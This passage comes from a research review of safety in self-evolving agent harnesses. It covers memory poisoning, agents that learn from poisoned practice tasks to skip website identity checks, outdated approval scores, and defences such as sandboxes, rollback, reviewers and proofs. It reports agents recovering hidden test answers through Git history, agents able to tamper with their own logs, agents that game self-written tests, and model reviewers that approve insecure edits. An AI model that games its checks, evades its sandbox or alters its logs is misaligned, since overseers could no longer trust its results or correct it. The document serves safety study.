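The last column is a control for prompt length, since a longer prompt alone can change a model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed within three points of the originals. This is good evidence that the content of the memories caused the difference.

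The memories probably make agents less safe because they describe how to finish a task and not when to refuse one. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories had encouraged the agent to act. Others had mainly helped it format its output correctly, so some of the rise in unsafe behaviour came from agents becoming able to complete harmful requests they had previously failed at, rather than from reduced caution. These formatting cases made up up to 17 per cent of the total on BrowserART and between 18 and 39 per cent on the household tasks, depending on the model.

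Loading more memories at once made the agents less safe, and safety had not recovered after 800 steps. When GPT-4o's memory also included refusals of harmful requests, the rise in harmful behaviour was much smaller, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

Retraining a model on its own output can have a similar effect. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of models from three families fell from 96–99 per cent to about 70–75 per cent over 500 steps.

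### Faults in outside material

Agents that import tools from the internet can import faults with them. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the 371 samples.

Practice tasks can also be a source of faults. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could alter a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, so that it put a hidden flaw into other programs and into new copies of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether something similar could happen to coding agents that rewrite themselves. They improved agents on faulty tasks, then ran the resulting versions three times on each of ten clean tasks that involved fetching a web page. They counted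 how often the agents' code skipped the check that confirms a website's identity. Without this check, an attacker on the network can read or change the data.

The researchers tested Hyperagents, the DGM and SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), a system that also rewrites its own harness. The last column gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each separate run of self-improvement:

| System | Model | Insecure solutions in each run |
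|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 |
| DGM with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 |
| DGM with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 |
| DGM with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 |

In the control runs, agents that improved on clean tasks never skipped the check.

SICA and Hyperagents picked up the fault in essentially their released form, but the DGM did so only after Roesner and Kohno changed its prompt. The original prompt is a request for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and early trials with it produced no insecure tools. An attacker who controlled only the tasks could not make the prompt change needed to get the result in the table.

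The results also depended on the model. With gpt-oss-120b, the altered DGM wrote an insecure tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, the tools DGM wrote kept the check on by default, although the same model dropped the check in SICA and Hyperagents. A model that avoids a fault in one harness may therefore reproduce it in another.

SICA has a committee of three model-based reviewers, but the insecure instructions passed its review. In the Sonnet run, the agent described the instruction as bad security practice and proposed a weaker version. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the original instruction remained.

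A result of 30 out of 30 shows that an affected agent wrote insecure code very consistently, but gives little indication of how often agents become affected. The table covers only 11 runs, and Roesner and Kohno chose this fault after trying five kinds in early experiments. Agents mostly did not pick up a hidden backdoor, for example. In a later attempt using code that skipped the signature check on login tokens, the altered DGM produced 43 insecure solutions out of 48, Hyperagents 35 and SICA 15. Every improvement task was also faulty, and the researchers leave open whether a few faulty tasks hidden among many sound ones would have the same effect.

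Once an agent had the fault, further improvement often failed to remove it. Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent from each system and continued its self-improvement on other tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were still insecure afterwards:

| Tasks used for further improvement | DGM with a changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
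| Tasks aimed at this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks had almost no effect because code that skips the check still works on a legitimate website and loses no points. The researchers knew about this particular fault when they designed the tasks that did help. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the insecure instruction. SICA kept it in a milder form, and the DGM kept its insecure tool alongside a new, safe one.

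### Approval under old rules

A version can also become unsafe without changing, if the rules change. Suppose the company decides in June that its database agent must never show phone numbers. In May, version B, which shows them, scored 0.76, and version C, which hides them, scored 0.70. B will still rank first unless someone retests the archive under the new rule.

Shah and Kathrotia's warning about out-of-date archive scores is based on another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The experiment started with a program that checked for permission before every protected action. Language models edited the program to use fewer resources. Some of the edited programs stored the result of the permission check and repeated the check only when the permission's version number changed. These programs passed every test.

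The researchers then changed how permission worked. In one variant, a permission could depend on a higher-level one, and withdrawing the higher-level permission cancelled the lower one without changing its version number. The program that checked less often went on acting without permission. The original program was still correct because it checked every time.

Zhang and colleagues ran 48 searches, half with the open-source program OpenEvolve and half with parts of the DGM's code. The rules changed after the eighth edit. When the system chose programs by their old scores, 22 of the 48 searches were using an unsafe program, and the same 22 programs were still in use after 100 edits. In all 22 searches, the archive contained a correct alternative.

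In a paired test, the researchers continued the searches from 20 edits to 60, either after rescoring the archives or with the old scores. With rescoring, none of the 48 chosen programs was unsafe on the main tests, and three were unsafe on a separate set with new combinations of events. With the old scores, 22 were unsafe on the main tests and 25 on the separate set.

The results also depended on which version the system retested. In a related experiment with 72 searches, retesting only the version that the next edit would build on left 22 unsafe programs in use, the same number as no retesting. Retesting the version in use left none on the main tests and two on the separate set.

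The figure of 22 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the tasks were simulations and the researchers chose a rule change that would break this kind of shortcut. All 22 failures came from searches in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits, and none came from searches in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them. In a similar test with real permission software, the failures appeared with Sonnet instead. The experiment does show that an outdated score can keep an unsafe version in use while a safe one sits unused in an archive.

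Unsafe code can also stay in use when the scores are up to date, because some loops keep the current version if it and all the new proposals fail their tests. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the loops selected 346 unsafe versions after full testing began, all for this reason.

An approval can also go out of date when the agent changes and the rules stay the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that an agent needs new approval when the changed part can influence a protected action, whichever file that part is in. A new memory might therefore need approval as much as new code does. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that preserving stored information does not make it safe to reuse in a different role.

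### Telling harmful drift from chance

Safety scores vary by chance, as task scores do. Suppose the database agent refuses 36 of 40 improper requests before a round of edits and 32 of 40 afterwards. Its refusal rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 400 requests in each test and the same rates, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

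Results can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran frozen solutions from the DGM's archive, which holds 245 versions and 6,006 evaluations. It separates ordinary variation between reruns from the effects of busy processors and changes in the grading software. A test for harmful drift therefore needs repeated runs of the unchanged agent under the same conditions as the evolved one.

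Das and colleagues made such a comparison between agents that could rewrite their harness and paired agents that could not. On the final set of tests, the evolved agents completed more tasks (47.2 per cent, compared with 35.7) but behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the unevolved agents never did. However, the researchers had searched for tests that the unevolved agents passed and the evolved ones failed, so the lack of unsafe behaviour among the unevolved agents is largely a result of how the tests were selected.

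Across all the tests the search tried, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the unevolved ones failed 833 (24 per cent). In 514 tests only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the unevolved one did. Counting only the 514 would overstate the harm. The full counts probably overstate it too, because the search kept revising tests to find failures in the evolved agents.

Das and colleagues criticise Shao and colleagues for comparing overall results before and after evolution without tracing failures to particular changes. The criticism applies most to the AFlow result, which compares one improved workflow with one original. The fall in refusals is far too large to be explained by the chance selection of test requests, but a second search might have produced a safer workflow. The criticism applies less to the 40 handwritten histories, because the models never failed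 without them.

Independent runs are also more informative than many versions from the same run, because related versions share faults. In one analysis by Zhang and colleagues, 14 unsafe cases came from only three lineages. Results from one set-up may not apply to another. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested 328 cases of risky stored content on seven harnesses, and changing either the harness or the model substantially changed how well the agent contained the risk.

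The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and change nothing else. Das and colleagues did not isolate a single change, since their unevolved agents lacked all of them. For the database agent, someone could restore the deleted line about phone numbers in the latest version and repeat the same requests. If the agent then stops revealing the numbers, and the same happens in several separate lineages, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

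## Which safeguards have been tried, and what do they leave uncovered?

Shah and Kathrotia reduce safe design to the rule that the harness that changes must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. An agent can obey this rule and still become unsafe. For example, agents learned insecure instructions from poisoned practice tasks, and those instructions were in prompts the agents were meant to edit. Researchers have therefore added tests, reviews and, more recently, mathematical proofs.

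### Scoring code and logs outside the agent's reach

The outer program can keep the scoring code, the answers and the logs in storage that the agent cannot write to. It runs the agent in one place, then copies the result to another for scoring. This blocks direct edits to the scoring code and has few drawbacks beyond a more complicated set-up.

Roesner and Kohno found a gap in the sandboxes of both Hyperagents and the DGM. For each programming task, the agent received a Git repository reset to a point before the tests and reference solution existed. The later files were still in the repository's history, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes used ordinary Git commands to recover them. Roesner and Kohno removed the history, and the Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the fix. The older models in the original experiments may never have exploited the gap, so a sandbox that worked with one model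 needs checking again with a stronger one.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* keeps the answers and grading tests from the agent by adding them only after it has finished. A script then searches the traces for suspicious behaviour, and other agents check whatever it flags. They confirmed no cases of cheating in the reported results.

Such searches depend on logs that have not been tampered with. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of commercial coding harnesses in which agents could change or delete their own local logs. They recommend logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones.

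### Separate scores for guiding and selecting

A protected evaluator is of little use if the agent wrote it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that edit a policy and its tests together. These agents can raise their test results without improving the policy, and weaker agents often overwrite useful strategies while keeping easy tests. Asking for more careful checking may not help, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the test. If the database agent wrongly treats January as the start of the company's financial year, it may write that error into both a skill and the expected answers.

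The alternative is to guide the agent with one score and select versions with another that it cannot see, as AIDE² does. This requires more tasks, and the agent cannot learn from failures it never sees. The hidden score measures only what its tasks cover, so deleting a precaution, such as the line about phone numbers, may not lower it.

### Limits on files, permissions and network access

Many optimisers have a list of files or components that the proposer may edit. In Xu's multi-task experiment, the list includes the whole harness except for a small fixed program that calls the model, runs commands and records the run. *Exo* (2026) similarly separates a protected layer, which holds the agent's history, sandboxes and privileged resources, from an editable layer, which holds prompts, memory, tools and even the procedure for further self-improvement. A separate guardian controls whether an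 edited version starts running.

A file list restricts where an edit goes, but not what the edit does. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's code for deleting old messages, including the user's requests, was in a part of the harness where edits were permitted.

Permissions restrict what the code can do when it runs. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that an edited harness never be able to give itself more access to files, the network or other programs than its parent version had. Software outside the harness has to enforce this, since a model can break a rule that exists only in a prompt.

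A sandbox enforces some of these limits. It can also cut off the network, which prevents the agent from looking up published solutions or sending data out. Xu's proposer could reach only a few sites, such as those that distribute software packages, so it had to rely on the model's own knowledge and the run records. This makes tasks that require current information harder. A sandbox also gives no protection against bad habits that the agent keeps in normal use. For example, an agent that learns to skip a website's identity check inside a sandbox will also skip it outside.

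### Snapshots and rollback

If a bad edit gets through, the company can return to an earlier version. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves a file's contents before a tool changes it, so that someone can rewind the agent to an earlier turn and restore its files. The harness keeps the old contents only for a limited time.

Rewinding cannot take back anything that has left the computer. The company could restore the database agent's line about phone numbers, but not retrieve the numbers the agent had already sent.

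Rollback also depends on someone noticing the problem and finding its source. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), the optimiser AHE helps with this by recording which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break, so that the predictions can be checked against later results. If a fault is many versions old, restoring the version before it also discards every later improvement. Removing only the faulty edit keeps those improvements, but the agent then needs retesting because later edits may rely on the one removed.

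### Tests before and after acceptance

Shah and Kathrotia compared an optimiser that tested each change before keeping it, which used 100 trial runs, with one that did not, which used 24. The harnesses they produced fixed about the same number of held-out bugs, but the one built from tested changes was far cheaper to run. They estimate that the savings would cover the cost of the search within 100 tasks. With a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, the tested harness fixed 15 of 40 bugs and the other fixed 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

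These tests checked accuracy, cost and whether the new code ran, but not safety. In the earlier experiment with programs that needed a user's consent, safety tests worked very well when they covered every kind of situation from the start, and poorly when they covered only half of those kinds.

The number of tests matters as well. If an agent passes all $n$ independent safety tests, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level satisfies

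$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 40 tests, $p$ is about 7 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 300 tests, or 6,000 attempts across 20 proposed versions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proposes a rule for accepting improvements that accounts for this kind of uncertainty.

Some harness code may never run during the tests. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of open-source agent projects that found automated tests covered fewer than half the lines and branches in the code that handles model output. Tests could therefore miss a fault in an error handler that appears only when the model returns a malformed reply.

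Archived versions need retesting after the rules change. In the experiment on outdated approvals, rescoring the archives removed nearly all the unsafe programs. Running 300 tests on every version in an archive of 245, the size of the DGM's, would take 73,500 attempts. Testing the version in use immediately, and any other version only before the company adopts it, takes fewer attempts. The company still needs permission limits, because retesting can detect an unsafe version but doesn't restrict what it can do before then.

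### Review by models and people

A reviewer can question an edit that passes every test, but can still miss a security risk. In every case in the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three model reviewers on SICA's committee supported making the agent skip the website identity check. They raised objections about complexity and testing but none about security.

Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto any proposal that raised security issues. In the first round, the reviewer approved the insecure change, partly because the agent would otherwise fail its practice tasks. Half of the solutions to held-out tasks were then insecure. In the next round, the reviewer objected that the proposal gave up security for a better score, and all the solutions were secure. This was a single run, so it shows that a security reviewer can help but not how reliably. Roesner and Kohno suggest, but did not test,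 a veto that software enforces regardless of the score.

Even without pressure from a score, the best model auditors missed more than a tenth of the tampering planted for them to find. People may notice other problems, but their time is limited. L3M therefore lets agents take an action without approval if the harness can undo it or has limited its reach in advance. For other actions, a second model reviews the request and may suggest a safer method. A person decides only if the two models still disagree, and in unattended sessions the default is to refuse.

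L3M also ties some approvals to an exact text. When a person approves a build file, the harness stores a fingerprint of the version they read, and any later edit cancels the approval. The same method would suit the database agent's privacy instructions. The method guarantees that the approved text has not changed, but the person may have missed a problem when reading it.

### Other defences against poisoned tasks

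Roesner and Kohno also tested whether giving tasks names that suggested security would make an affected agent more careful. Agents that had learned to skip signature checks on login tokens solved all these tasks safely, but an affected version of Hyperagents still skipped the website identity check in a task called `secure_fetch`.

Further practice tasks helped affected agents only when they targeted the known fault. General security tasks probably failed because the relevant task did not mention a secure web address. The agents passed that task about half the time without using their insecure habit, so the search was unlikely to remove it. The habit returned on tasks that did mention such an address.

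The DGM's original prompt made the system harder to poison, apparently by accident, so deliberate security guidance might do better. Roesner and Kohno also propose a permanent set of internal security tasks that would count alongside any outside benchmark. Ordinary code scanners should find the obvious fault used in their experiment, but an attacker could choose a subtler one.

### Proving that a policy follows a rule

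Tests try a limited number of cases. A verifier examines code before it runs and rejects it unless it can show that the code follows a rule in every case. Linux uses one for eBPF, which lets users run their own programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. As *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains, the verifier rejects, for example, programs that contain unbounded loops or access memory outside their limits. An accepted program should not be able to crash or hang the kernel. However, users cannot write some useful programs in a form that the verifier accepts.

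*Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its harness, ext, lets an agent write policies for its own execution. Before each policy loads, a verifier proves that it satisfies specified rules. Coding agents such as Claude Code normally use fixed settings for when to shorten a long conversation, how to summarise it and how much reasoning to do. Wang and Akella argue that the agent could make some of these decisions better because it knows more about its current task.

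Suppose the database agent writes this policy for shortening its conversation:

```python
def messages_to_drop(messages, limit):
    if total_length(messages) <= limit:
        return []
    return [m for m in messages[:-10] if m.kind == "tool_output"]
```

When the conversation is too long, the policy drops tool outputs except those in the last ten messages. The company might require that a policy never drop a message from the user. This policy drops only tool outputs, so a verifier could prove that it follows the rule for any conversation. The same rule would have stopped Luna's code from deleting the user's requests.

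The proof would not show that the policy is wise, because an older tool output might contain column names that the agent needs for its next query. It also would not cover anything that the rule leaves out, such as keeping a warning about private data. The proof assumes that the harness labels messages correctly and that the verifier works. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a monitoring system based on eBPF, explicitly makes a similar assumption that the kernel, the verifier and the program that loads its code can be trusted. If the agent could edit the rules, it could make any policy pass.

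Wang and Akella tested ext's method of shortening conversations on a large programming job. Claude Opus 5.5 had to build a server like that of the social network Mastodon with a context limit of 100,000 tokens, once with ordinary Claude Code and once with ext. Claude Code ends a session if, three times in a row, the context fills up again immediately after being shortened. Wang and Akella present the trial as a case in which the timing of the shortening decides whether the build finishes. With only one run of each, the result could be due to luck, and whether a build finishes does not measure how many unsafe policies the verifier would stop.

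### What L3M proves

L3M extends this approach to tools that agents write. Eisenach and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and its agents write their new tools in Lean too. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of access that the agent's permissions allow, such as writing to certain folders or contacting certain websites. Any operation that uses that access requires the token. The tool's code must also declare the access it uses, and the harness checks the declaration before loading the tool. This lets an agent add tools without gaining new access.

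| What L3M proves | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | A link inside a folder may point elsewhere, so the harness has to check links when the tool runs |
| A new child agent never has more access than its parent, and no agent can give itself access | A person can later give an agent too much access |
| A new tool that the harness accepts directly uses only approved building blocks | The proof relies on the software that translates the tool's code and carries out its operations |
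| By default, the harness reviews every tool whose effects it can neither undo nor limit in advance | The reviewer may approve a harmful action, and a person can switch review off |
| The harness can restore the earlier contents of a file in its undo record | The proof assumes that Git returns exactly what it stored |

These proofs cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks work together across a whole session. They also have not proved that malicious Lean code cannot affect the computer while the harness is loading it.

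The proofs concern what an agent can do and don't address whether it should. If the database agent may read customer records and contact any website, a hostile instruction in a document could cause it to send the records out, and L3M would not prevent this. Preventing it requires narrower permissions. L3M restricts permissions in this way in its container tool, where a step that can read private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step in the same plan.

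### Should the outer parts stay fixed?

In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, handwritten improvement methods limit how fast a system can improve. Their experiment supports this for the proposer, since the agents improved much less when the original meta agent made every edit. They add that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, also be able to change its evaluation and its rule for choosing parents.

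Xu objects to limits on the harness for similar reasons. A list of permitted components excludes any mechanism that its designers did not imagine. Steps such as using a separate agent to organise traces may also compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

There are still strong reasons to keep some parts fixed, above all to keep scores comparable and to guard against a lenient evaluator. Zhang and colleagues fixed the evaluator and the choice of parents in their main experiments, and also used sandboxes and human oversight. Even Xu's experiment limits the number of added lines. Xu introduced this limit after early runs without one filled the harness with patterns that suited only individual tasks.

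So far, the benefits of self-editing have come mainly from changes to the proposer, while the most serious risks come from changes to the evaluator, acceptance rule, logs and permissions. Making the parent-selection rule editable did not improve on the handwritten rule. Current evidence therefore favours a design like *Exo*'s, in which the agent can change how it looks for improvements but not the protected mechanisms.

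The argument for changing the evaluator is stronger over longer periods. A fixed evaluator keeps its mistakes, and tasks that once distinguished good agents from bad ones may become too easy. People can revise the evaluator between runs and rescore old versions of the agent. This keeps scores comparable within each run, but the evaluation can improve only as fast as people can check the revisions. Zhang and colleagues' objection would matter more if agents became much better than people at designing tests.

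### What should researchers report?

Shah and Kathrotia propose three reporting standards for self-improving harnesses:

- Use separate tasks for search, validation and final testing, and report gains on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks over the same starting harness.
- Report the cost of the search separately from the cost of running the finished agent, and compare the agent with the original harness given the same amount of computing. The running cost should include failed tasks, since an average over solved tasks alone can hide long, expensive failures.
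- Test the harness with at least two model families or sizes, and switch off each new part in turn to see whether it helps.

In their own experiment, they report both kinds of cost and use two models, but they give no held-out scores with individual parts switched off. The standards also don't cover unsafe behaviour. Reports could add how many edits broke a rule, how many of those remained in the final version, and how the agent did on safety tests before and after the search. They should also state which parts the optimiser could edit, as *Hyperagents* does.

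### What may the database agent's optimiser edit?

For the company, a reasonable division would be:

| Part | May the optimiser edit it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and skills | Yes | The harness adds the privacy instructions from a protected file |
| Code that formats query results | Yes | Each change must pass the accuracy and safety tests |
| Database connection | No | It can only read data, and it hides phone numbers unless the manager's request calls for them |
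| Memory | Yes | Each entry records its source, and the harness treats it as untrusted |
| Control code | Yes | A separate program limits the number of queries and the cost |
| Proposer's prompt and tools | Yes | The company regularly compares the new proposer with the original on the same starting agent |
| Questions, answers and scoring code | No | Every version needs the same test |
| Acceptance rule and number of test questions | No | A weaker test would let more bad versions through |
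| Logs and archive | It may only add entries | Old results must remain available for checking |
| Permissions and network access | No | A new version must not gain more access than its parent |

If the optimiser finds a real error in the protected files, such as scoring code that rejects "240 customers", the proposer can suggest a correction and list the answers whose scores would change. A person reads those answers, updates the scoring code between runs and has the outer program rescore the archive before the search continues.
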